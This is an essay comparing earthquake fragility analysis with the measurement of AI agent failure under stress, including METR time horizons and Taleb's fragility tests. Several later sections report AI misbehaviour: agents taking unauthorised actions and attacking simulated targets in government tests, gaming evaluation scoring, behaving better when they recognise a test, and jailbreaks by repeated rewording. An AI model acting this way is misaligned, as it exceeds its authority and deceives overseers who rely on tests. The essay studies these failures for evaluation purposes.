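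For electrical and mechanical equipment, engineers often use shake-table tests of similar models. Many of these are qualification tests, in which the tester shakes the equipment at a required level and stops if it still works. Passing such a test gives only a lower bound on the equipment's capacity, much as a record without failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate.

Evidence also comes from past earthquakes. *A Bayesian Formulation of Seismic Fragility Analysis of Safety Related Equipment* (Wang, Pandey and Xie, 2013) reports that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body of the electricity industry, has kept a database since 1981 of how equipment performed in earthquakes. When such evidence is missing for a component, analysts rely on expert judgement.

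Simulation has become a practical alternative. In *Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Nuclear Power Plants Using Detailed Structural Models*, Kasapoglu and Sezen (2024) modelled a large water tank in an imaginary plant in Savannah, Georgia. They adapted 20 recorded ground motions to the site and increased their strength step by step until the bolts holding the tank failed. They compared the resulting curve with curves from two common simplified methods and with a generic curve from past experience.

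Both simplified methods gave more cautious results than the detailed simulation. Kasapoglu and Sezen describe using generic curves as a conservative approach, but for this tank the generic curve was the least cautious option because it gave the lowest probability of failure.

In one of the simplified methods, about four fifths of β_U² came from uncertainty about the frequency at which the building naturally sways. If that frequency matches the tank's own, the tank shakes much harder. Engineers can use this kind of breakdown to decide what to investigate next. Here, measuring the sway of the real building would reduce the uncertainty in the tank's curve far more than testing its bolts.

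### Turning a margin into a rule

According to Wang and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a new plant's HCLPF capacity to be at least 1.67 times its design earthquake. The NRC defines this capacity for the whole plant, as the ground motion at which the probability of core damage is 1%. A plant designed for 0.3 g must therefore have a capacity of at least 0.5 g.

The same margin can correspond to quite different probabilities of failure, because the rule constrains only one point on the curve. If a plant meets the rule exactly and its β_C is 0.43, like the tank's, the probability of core damage in the design earthquake is about 1 in 4,600. If β_C is 0.3, the probability is about 1 in 37,000, because the curve falls more steeply below the 1% point.

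A standard that the American Society of Civil Engineers published in 2005 requires the probability of unacceptable performance to be below 1% in the design earthquake and below 10% in one that is 50% stronger. The tank's mean curve reaches 1% at 0.33 g and 10% at 0.52 g, so the tank meets both requirements for a design earthquake of up to about 0.33 g. A component with the same 1% point but a steeper curve could fail the 10% requirement.

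These rules still depend on demand frequency, because somebody has to choose the design earthquake. Ellingwood gives a typical frequency of once in 2,500 years for shaking that exceeds it. If seismologists have underestimated that frequency, a plant can satisfy the margin and still face strong shaking more often than intended.

When seismologists revise their estimates, engineers don't have to start again. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC told US plants to re-examine the earthquakes they might face. EPRI's *Seismic Evaluation Guidance* (2012) sets out how to compare the new estimates with each plant's design earthquake and existing HCLPF capacity, and to do further work where necessary.

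### How much depends on the assumptions

The lognormal shape is an assumption, based on the argument that a component's capacity is the product of many independent factors. The logarithm of that product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution. But the lognormal curve gives every component some chance of failing under almost no shaking, whereas real components have a minimum strength.

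Ellingwood tested the assumption by switching to Weibull curves with the same medians and relative spread. At Limerick, the mean probability of core damage roughly tripled and the HCLPF capacity fell by a third, from 0.32 g to 0.21 g. The changes were much smaller at the Maine Yankee plant.

He replies that a factor of three would hardly affect a regulator's decision, given how uncertain the hazard curve is. This is a reasonable argument for the annual probability, but it doesn't apply to the HCLPF capacity, which engineers use because it leaves out the hazard curve. A drop of a third in that capacity could easily decide whether a plant meets its required margin. The choice of shape for the fragility curve therefore matters more for the HCLPF capacity, even though it is supposed to be the more dependable measure.

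Peak acceleration may also be a poor measure of stress. A long earthquake can do more damage than a short one with the same peak, because it bends the structure back and forth more times. Ellingwood would prefer to measure the energy the structure absorbs. Salmon and Whittaker (2015), in *Including Correlated Failure Modes in Seismic Fragilty Analysis*, think it would be more reasonable to use the acceleration at the frequency to which the component responds most.

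The model allows for this weakness by including differences between earthquakes with the same peak in β_R. Salmon and Whittaker cite an industry value of 0.24 for ground motion alone, which would account for more than 90% of β_R² for the tank. But β_R covers only variation around the typical earthquake. If earthquakes at a site are consistently longer than those the curve is based on, the whole curve is in the wrong place.

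The role of judgement is probably a bigger problem. In the 1989 study, four experienced consultants estimated the capacities of the same components from the same drawings and description of the shaking. They then discussed their differences and could revise their estimates. The table shows the final ranges for four of the components.

| Component | HCLPF capacity | Median capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
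| Water tank at ground level | 0.28 to 0.32 g | 0.54 to 0.83 g |
| Heat exchanger on an upper floor | 0.39 to 0.44 g | 1.00 to 1.18 g |
| Block wall on an upper floor | 0.32 to 0.63 g | 1.30 to 2.10 g |
| Electrical cabinet on an upper floor | 0.09 to 0.15 g | 0.30 to 1.88 g |

If a plant needed a block wall with an HCLPF capacity of 0.5 g, whether the wall passed would depend on which consultant the owner hired. When the analysts discussed their estimates, they moved closer together only where they already nearly agreed, and some of the estimates for the wall and the cabinet moved further apart. In the first round, the analysts disagreed about as much on HCLPF capacities as on medians, although an expert panel had expected closer agreement on HCLPF capacities. Kennedy and colleagues expect larger differences in practice, where analysts would also have to decide for themselves what counts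 as failure.

A more prescriptive method reduces the disagreement. The analyst follows rules for choosing cautious values of strength, damping and other inputs, and treats the resulting capacity as the HCLPF capacity, without estimating A_m, β_R or β_U. Two of the consultants used both methods, and their results typically differed by 11% with the prescriptive method and 30% with fragility curves. However, if a rule is wrong, everyone who follows it makes the same error.

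All four consultants agreed that even the highest HCLPF estimate for each component was conservative. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because the consultants had similar training and had not tested these components to failure.

Fragility curves also usually assume that the design was right and that the builders followed it. Ellingwood cites surveys of ordinary buildings suggesting that random variation in strengths and loads explains only about 10% of failures. Much of the rest comes from mistakes in design and construction. Nuclear plants have stricter inspections, and when he lowered the median capacities to represent plausible mistakes, the mean probability of core damage changed little. But he warns that this method covers only mistakes that have the same effect as weakening a component. A gross error can make a part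 critical that the analysts had considered unimportant, and a larger β_U does not correct for that.

### Tests against real earthquakes

The most convincing test of a fragility curve would be to compare its predictions with the damage from a real earthquake. The studies by Ellingwood and by Kasapoglu and Sezen only compare calculations with other calculations. Kasapoglu and Sezen write that nobody has comprehensively investigated how conservative the usual simplified methods are.

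Damage to ordinary buildings is only a rough guide to fragility. Ellingwood points out that a damaged wall doesn't show whether the equipment attached to it would still have worked. Damage surveys also generally don't report what percentage of buildings were damaged. Like AI incident records, they count failures without measuring exposure.

Wang and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to update a curve with both failures and survivals. If one such water tank survives shaking of 0.6 g, very low median capacities become less plausible, and its HCLPF capacity rises from 0.33 g to about 0.40 g. If ten identical tanks survive 0.6 g in ten separate earthquakes, the HCLPF capacity rises to about 0.54 g. Ten tanks side by side in one earthquake would give less evidence, because they would all experience the same ground motion.

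Checking the claim behind an HCLPF capacity takes much more data. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 60 independent survivals at that acceleration, without a failure, to show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 5%, but few plants ever experience such shaking.

Engineers can produce the missing failures on shake tables if the equipment is small enough to fit. In 1989, Kennedy and colleagues recommended that independent investigators predict how a component will fail and at what level of shaking, and publish their predictions before the test. Analysts could then check whether their capacity estimates are as conservative as they believe, without waiting for an earthquake.

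## Failure probability under stress in AI systems

A fragility curve needs a measure of stress on its horizontal axis. Earthquake engineers use the peak acceleration of the ground, which an instrument can record at any site. AI evaluators have to choose their own measure, and a poor choice gives a curve that holds only for the tests used to produce it.

### Choosing a measure of stress

A good measure of stress has three properties. Testers can determine it before the system runs, the probability of failure rises with it, and little else affects that probability at a given stress. The last property is the hardest to achieve for AI. Suppose the measure is task length, and an agent fails on 5% of well-defined 1-hour tasks and 45% of vague ones. An evaluator who tests equal numbers of both will report a failure probability of 25% at 1 hour, but the probability for a customer with only vague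 tasks is 45%.

| Possible stress | How a tester could measure it | What else affects failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disturbance of the input | Share of misspelled words or failing tool calls | Which words or tools |
| Distance from the training data | No agreed scale | How well the model generalises |
| Length of the task | Time a skilled person needs | Type of task, clarity of the goal |
| Number of hostile attempts | A count | Skill of the attacker |
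| Breadth of permissions | A list of access rights | Which rights, and for what task |

Permissions are difficult to put on a scale. An agent that can read and send email has broader permissions than one that can only read it, but there is no obvious way to compare sending email with deleting files.

Distance from the training data is an appealing measure of stress because models tend to do worse on unfamiliar material, but outsiders rarely know what a model has seen. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Without the tasks that METR had made public, it was 40% lower. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the model did well on them because it is good at optimisation problems, which several of them involve. It is hard to tell from the results alone whether a task was easy for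 the model or familiar to it.

Image classifiers have a much cleaner measure of stress, the size of the change to the picture. In *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023) gradually increased this "external stress", using changes designed to mislead the network. They also applied "internal stress" by removing more and more of the network's parameters. They called a parameter fragile if removing it made the network perform worse than a baseline, robust if it made little difference, and antifragile if performance improved. Retraining only the robust and antifragile parameters made some networks more accurate on the altered pictures. This kind of test is harder to apply to language agents, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while changing twenty others can leave it the same.

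Engineers can also combine several kinds of stress in one curve. Dunn, Kavvada and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Methods for Modeling Electrical Grid Component Failures*, use

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + exp[−Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − αᵢ)])

Each xᵢ is a stress such as wind speed, αᵢ is the level the component can withstand, and βᵢ determines how steeply the probability of failure rises around that level. An AI evaluator could use task length as one stress and the share of failing tool calls as another. Combining stresses requires more tests, since five levels of each of three stresses make 125 combinations.

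### METR's time horizon as a fragility curve

METR's time horizon comes from the same kind of curve, with the logarithm of task length as the only stress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Skilled people first complete each task, and the geometric mean of their times is the task's length. An agent then attempts each task about eight times, and an attempt fails if it misses a pass mark set in advance. METR also checks for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and re-scores them where necessary.

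For a task of length t, the fitted curve is

P(failure | t) = 1 / (1 + (h/t)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when t = h, and β is the steepness of the curve. A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. Solving for t gives the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds with probability p, was 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the horizon is 289 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β) minutes. At 80%, this gives 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β = 0.585. At 99%, the horizon on this curve is 289 × (1/99)^(1/0.585), or 0.11 minutes, so Claude reaches 99% success only on tasks of about 7 seconds or less.

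METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the result would be much more sensitive to faulty tasks and to the choice of method.

### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need. The probability of success is then

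P(success | t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

so the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. This is what we would expect if a task is a chain of steps, the agent can fail at any of them, and it can't recover from a failure. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon is h × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about h/69, where h is the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 this is 4.2 minutes, 37 times the logistic curve's estimate.

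This model's 50% horizon is very uncertain. Under the half-life model, the 95% interval for that horizon corresponds to a 99% horizon between 1.6 and 18 minutes.

The half-life model also does not match the other measured point, predicting an 80% horizon of 93 minutes when METR estimated 27. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with Weibull curves and found a shape parameter below 1 for every AI model, which means the failure rate falls as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned the constant failure rate because of this result.

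As Ord had already pointed out, a mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces a falling failure rate, so a falling rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant rate of 0.1 failures per hour and the other half a constant rate of 2. The agent succeeds on 52% of 1-hour tasks. A single constant rate would imply 27% success on 2-hour tasks, but the true figure is 42%, because the hard tasks cause most of the failures at both lengths.

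### How much the tail depends on the curve

The table gives the 99% horizon under four assumptions. The constant-rate curve is calculated from the 50% horizon alone, and the other curves pass through both the 50% and 80% horizons. For Claude Mythos Preview, the calculation uses a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

| Assumed curve | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
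| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant failure rate | 4.2 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Lognormal, as for earthquakes | 25 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Logistic | 7 seconds | 4.2 minutes |
| Weibull | 2.5 seconds | 2.1 minutes |

The longest and shortest estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 100 for Opus 4.5 and 7 for Mythos Preview. The factor for Mythos Preview could be larger, because METR could establish only that the model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. If the 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the constant-rate estimate would double to 28 minutes, but the logistic estimate would fall to 50 seconds. Because a higher 50% horizon flattens the logistic curve and lowers predicted success on short tasks, METR's lower bound on the 50% horizon does not give a lower bound on the 99% horizon.

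We can't tell from the data whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven language models better and the logistic curve another seven. In Ord's account of these fits, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart where failure rates are around 0.01%.

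METR compared several types of curve by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Logistic curves with the same steepness for every model predicted best. Such curves never cross, so this result strengthens the suspicion that the crossing between the curves for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an artefact.

Failures on easy tasks have a large effect on the logistic curve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The original curve was shallower because it had to fit a few failures on very short tasks, and this raised the estimate for long ones. METR also tried a curve that never exceeds 99.5% success, which implies that no task is short enough for the agent to succeed 99.9% of the time.

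Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's November 2026 update to its measurements includes much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make the 50% horizons of strong models more accurate, but measuring a 99% horizon also requires many short tasks.

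For now, developers would do better to make claims at success rates they can observe. An equivalent of the HCLPF capacity would be the longest task on which we are 95% confident that an agent fails at most 5% of the time. The logistic curve for Opus 4.5 reaches 5% failure on tasks of about 2 minutes, without allowing for uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues warned that they couldn't confidently measure horizons even at 95% success.

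### What task length leaves out

Task length predicts failure only roughly. A lognormal curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons has a spread β of 2.8, compared with 0.43 for the water tank. With that spread, the length at which the agent fails typically varies by a factor of 16 from one task to another, so factors other than length must matter a great deal.

METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% failure probability therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about which kind of task the agent will get. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, the figure would be only 62.5%.

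Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Time horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

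The probability of failure doesn't rise steadily with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AIs. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's curve converts human time into difficulty for AIs, which would be a better horizontal axis than human time.

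Task length is uncertain. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same software problems, so a "1-hour task" means little unless the evaluator states who was timed. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length. These errors flatten the curve of success against task length, because tasks recorded as equally long differ in true length. A rough correction, which METR stresses is very uncertain, lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but raises its 80% horizon from about 70 to 76 minutes. On the logistic curve, the correction raises the 99% horizon from 19 to 71 seconds.

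Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. In OpenAI's internal use, the length of tasks that agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. But employees may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it does on a fixed set of tasks.

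### Agents under ordinary disturbances

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then kept the tasks the same but reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of tools and data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

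Robustness here is the success rate under disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered scores more, and the effect varied considerably between models. This is somewhat surprising, since rewording seems a milder stress than a broken tool.

A ratio of success rates can hide a large change in failures. If success falls from 99% to 98%, the robustness score is 0.99, although failures have doubled. If it falls from 50% to 40%, the score is 0.8, but failures have risen by only a fifth. For a system that must be very reliable, the ratio of failure rates is more informative.

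Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether repeated attempts have the same outcome. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts at every task has a consistency of 0.36. Both have the same success rate, but users can learn which tasks to avoid giving the first agent.

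Across two years of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and barely any on the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall score because an average could hide rare but catastrophic ones.

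Robustness did not vary systematically with task difficulty. If this holds more widely, testers could measure the effects of difficulty and disturbance separately, without testing every combination. But the experiment used only one rate of tool failure, so the results give a single point on a fragility curve. Testers could get the rest of the curve by raising the rate in steps from 0% to, say, 60%.

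The results also depend on the scaffold, the program that runs the model and gives it tools. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each set of tasks and acknowledge that others could give different results. Pan and colleagues cite experiments with injected network faults in which reliability depended on both the model and the software around the agent.

### Unsanctioned actions under fixed conditions

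An agent's failure to finish a task is usually harmless, but doing something nobody authorised is more serious. In one 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, this happened in 10 of 122 runs, or 8% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 15%).

The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, which would mean 14 failures for Astra and 3 for Sol. In that case, three more failures by Sol would make the difference statistically insignificant.

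These are conditional probabilities of failure at one level of stress, so they don't measure how much the rates would fall with narrower permissions or with the safeguards on. To measure that, testers would have to repeat the runs, changing one condition at a time.

The rates also combine an agent's tendency to attempt an attack with its ability to complete one. A less capable model could try just as often but complete fewer attacks. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would separate tendency from ability. This matters for forecasting because a model that often tries and fails could become much more dangerous as its skills improve.

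### Attackers search for the worst input

These averages understate the danger from an attacker, who searches for the worst input. Evaluators can account for this by plotting the probability that at least one attempt succeeds against the attacker's effort.

Suppose one rewording in 1,000 always makes an agent obey a harmful request, and the others never do. An attacker who tries n rewordings at random then has a probability of 1 − 0.999ⁿ of succeeding at least once.

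| Attempts | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that at least one succeeds | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |

This curve is useful for designing defences. If the developer blocks an account after 10 refused requests, an attacker with one account has a 1% chance of succeeding, but an attacker with 300 accounts has a 95% chance.

The number of attempts doesn't fully measure stress, because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. The order of the requests may also matter. Pan and colleagues cite a study of conversations under adversarial pressure, in which abrupt changes of meaning sharply increased the rate of inconsistent answers. A curve based on one team's attacks is therefore only a lower bound on what a better team could achieve with the same number of attempts.

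### Agents that recognise a test

A water tank responds to shaking in the same way on a shake table as in an earthquake. An AI agent may behave differently if something in its instructions or surroundings indicates a test. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and never fails in those, but fails with probability f in the others. The testers will measure

measured failure rate = (1 − r) × f

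If the agents in the institute's 122 runs had recognised half of the tests and behaved well in those, the 8% would mean 16% in unrecognised situations. A test can also overstate the failure rate, because an agent that concludes that its targets are simulated may take actions it would avoid on real ones.

Recognition can even reverse the slope of a fragility curve, because extreme tests often look artificial. The following figures are invented.

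| Stress | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure probability in unrecognised tests | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of tests the agent recognises | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Measured failure rate | 4.5% | 10% | 5% |

The agent appears about as safe under high stress as under low stress, but it is ten times as likely to fail when it doesn't recognise the test. Testers should therefore be suspicious of a failure rate that falls as stress rises.

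Testers can check whether an agent behaves differently because it recognizes a test by keeping the stress fixed and changing how realistic the test appears, for example by replacing invented company names and empty mailboxes with material from real work. If the failure rate changes, recognition is a likely reason. They can also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though an agent may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Developers can compare test results with records of ordinary use for common failures, but they have to rely on simulations for attacks on other people's systems. This error is therefore hardest to rule out for the most serious failures.

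## Fragility as harm from variability

Fragility curves treat one level of stress at a time, but real stress is rarely constant. Suppose an AI agent fails on 6% of its tasks when 10% of its tool calls break, on 10% when 20% break, and on 24% when 30% break. If 20% of calls break every day, the agent fails on 10% of tasks. If the share alternates daily between 10% and 30%, the agent fails on 15% of tasks on average, although the average stress is the same.

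In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012), Nassim Taleb and the mathematician Raphael Douady define something as fragile if its extreme losses grow when conditions become more variable. They also propose a quick test for fragility that doesn't require knowing any probabilities, so it would be useful for failures that nobody can predict.

### The definition

Let X be an outcome for which low values are bad, such as a shop's monthly profit, and let f(x) be its probability density. The definition uses four quantities:

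- Ω is a reference value in the middle of the distribution, such as the average profit.
- K is a threshold below Ω, beyond which a loss counts as serious.
- s⁻ is the spread on the harmful side. It is the average amount by which X falls short of Ω, counting months above Ω as zero.
- ξ is the expected loss beyond the threshold. It is the same average, but only months below K count.

In symbols,

s⁻ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, for x from −∞ to Ω

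ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, for x from −∞ to K

The fragility of X at K is the rate at which ξ rises with s⁻:

V = ∂ξ/∂s⁻

Suppose the shop's profit is normally distributed with a mean of $10,000 and a standard deviation of $5,000. The table shows what happens if the standard deviation rises by 10%.

| Threshold K | ξ before | ξ after | Increase | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 (the mean) | $1,995 | $2,194 | 10% | 1 |
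| $0 | $270 | $420 | 56% | 0.68 |
| −$5,000 | $22 | $53 | 140% | 0.11 |

A small error in the estimated spread therefore becomes a large error in the expected loss from rare disasters, which is the main reason Taleb and Douady care about V. But V falls as the threshold K moves further out, because the amounts of money get smaller, so we can compare two systems only at the same K. Taleb and Douady add that one system can be more fragile than another at one threshold and much less fragile at a different one.

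V also depends on how bad a failure is, not only on how easily the system reaches one. Taleb and Douady deliberately include the size of the loss because two systems can cross the threshold equally often but suffer very different damage. In the terms used so far, V is partly a measure of risk.

### The coffee cup

Taleb and Douady argue that anything breakable that has survived for a while must respond to stress in a particular way. Their example is a porcelain coffee cup, and the argument has three premises:

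1. Small shocks are far more common than large ones. The Earth has close to 8,000 earthquakes below magnitude 2 every day, for instance.
2. The cup is still intact.
3. If harm were proportional to the size of the shock, all those small shocks would have broken the cup by now.

It follows that a large shock does disproportionately more harm than a small one. If h(z) is the harm from a shock of size z, then

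h(nz) > n × h(z) for n > 1, up to the point where the cup breaks

A fall from 30 feet is about 9,000 times as high as a jump of one millimetre. Taleb and Douady calculate that if the jump did a 9,000th of the fall's damage, a person would die within hours from walking around the living room.

The third premise assumes that harm accumulates. This is reasonable for porcelain, less so for a body that heals between shocks, and false for a fixed AI model, because easy requests don't wear it down. A million easy requests without a failure are therefore no evidence about the shape of the model's response to hard ones.

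Taleb and Douady also infer more from the inequality than it supports. They say it means that harm curves upwards, so that each extra unit of stress does more damage than the last. Suppose shocks of size 1, 2 and 3 do harm of 1, 6 and 10. One shock of size 3 is much worse than three of size 1, as the inequality requires. But alternating between sizes 1 and 3 does an average harm of 5.5 per shock, which is less than the 6 from steady shocks of size 2. The coffee-cup argument therefore shows that one big shock is worse than many small ones with the same total, but not that variable stress is worse than steady stress at every level.

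### The transfer theorem

We can usually observe how a system responds to stress more easily than the distribution of its losses. The transfer theorem connects the two. Let X be the source of stress, with low values again harmful, and let Y = φ(X) be the outcome, where φ is increasing below Ω and φ(Ω) = Ω. Then Y is more fragile at φ(K) than X is at K if and only if

∫ w(x) φ″(x) dx < 0, for x from −∞ to Ω

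The second derivative φ″ measures how the response bends, and is negative where losses accelerate. The weight w says how much a bend at each point matters. If λ is the parameter that controls the spread of X, and F is its cumulative distribution, then

w(x) = [∂P_K(x)/∂λ] / [∂P_K(Ω)/∂λ] − [∂P(x)/∂λ] / [∂P(Ω)/∂λ]

where P(x) is the integral of F up to x, and P_K(x) is the same integral with F capped at its value at K.

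For a normal distribution with K two standard deviations below Ω, w is positive in the tail and turns negative about one standard deviation below Ω. Losses that accelerate in the tail therefore make Y more fragile than X. Similar acceleration near the centre makes Y less fragile than X, because it magnifies ordinary losses proportionally more than extreme ones.

In the simplest case, the response bends downwards in the tail and is straight elsewhere. A second theorem shows that Y is then more fragile than X, provided K is far enough out (at least 1.585 standard deviations for a normal distribution). A tester who knows that losses accelerate throughout the tail therefore needs to know little else about the distribution. If the response bends downwards in some places and upwards in others, the answer depends on w, and therefore on the distribution, which the method was meant to avoid having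 to know.

### The three-point test

Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, turn the theory into a test that needs only three measurements. Let f(α) be the harm at stress α. If stress alternates between α − Δ and α + Δ, its average is still α, but the average harm changes by

H = [f(α − Δ) + f(α + Δ)]/2 − f(α)

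If H is above 0, variability increases harm and the system counts as fragile. If H is 0, variability does not affect harm. If H is below 0, the system does better under variable stress, and Taleb calls such a system **antifragile**.

To see why H measures curvature, we can expand f around α:

f(α ± Δ) ≈ f(α) ± Δ f′(α) + (Δ²/2) f″(α)

The terms in f′ cancel when we take the average, which leaves

H ≈ (Δ²/2) f″(α)

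H is therefore positive where harm is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. This is a special case of Jensen's inequality, under which the average value of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average input.

Taleb and Douady give the example of a government that expects 9% unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%, so H is (75 + 550)/2 − 200, or 112.5 billion. If unemployment is equally likely to be 8% or 10%, the government will underestimate its average deficit by that amount, even though its forecast of average unemployment is correct.

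Convexity often comes from size. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders had built up enormous unauthorised positions. The bank sold about $70 billion of stock index futures in three days, which pushed prices down. Taleb and colleagues argue that ten sales of $7 billion over several weeks would have cost the bank far less.

H is useful because it can be right even when the model behind it is wrong. Taleb compares it to an inaccurate tape measure, which gives the wrong height for a child but still shows whether the child is growing. If a model overstates harm by a fixed amount, or by an amount proportional to stress, the error cancels out of H. Other errors don't cancel, so Taleb and colleagues state three conditions for relying on H: the distribution of losses has a single peak, the model's bias doesn't change sign, and the higher-order differences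 don't have opposite signs. The last condition roughly means the curve doesn't start to bend the other way at more extreme stress. For a new AI system, nobody can check this without testing at those stress levels.

### Banks and public debt

In the working paper, f is usually a profit or a capital ratio, so the sign is reversed and a negative H means fragile. Taleb and colleagues simulated a scenario of almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016 for 12 large American banks. They measured the change in each bank's Tier 1 ratio, its core capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. They then made credit growth, credit losses and income either all worse or all better by one or two mean deviations (the typical distance of each variable from its average).

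| Bank | Change in capital ratio, central scenario | H at one mean deviation | H at two mean deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank 2 | −13.7 points | −2.04 | −12.33 |
| Bank 3 | −8.5 points | −2.10 | −6.64 |
| Bank 4 | −2.8 points | −1.01 | −3.36 |
| Bank 6 | −15.1 points | −0.16 | −0.69 |
| Bank 9 | +2.3 points | −0.003 | −0.01 |

Bank 3 loses another 7.58 points when conditions are one mean deviation worse than the central scenario, but regains only 3.38 points when they are one mean deviation better. H is (−7.58 + 3.38)/2 = −2.10. All 12 banks had a negative H under this combined shock.

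The test changes the ranking considerably. Bank 4 looks fairly safe in the ordinary stress test, but it would suffer badly if conditions were slightly worse than the scenario assumes. Bank 6 loses 15 points of capital, the second-largest loss. But only two banks are less fragile by H, because Bank 6's losses don't accelerate much as conditions worsen.

Bank 11 loses 13.3 points, the fourth-largest loss, but its H is positive when only economic growth varies, so it counts as antifragile to growth. Taleb and colleagues give an explanation that is arithmetically correct but unlikely to reassure many regulators: a bank's credit losses also shrink its assets, which raises the ratio of capital to assets.

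The last two columns show the effect of doubling Δ. If the curvature were constant, this would multiply H by 4. It multiplies H by 6 for Bank 2, and by more than 8 for Bank 8, which isn't in the table. Both banks' losses accelerate faster at larger Δ, so a tester who used only the smaller Δ would have missed much of the danger.

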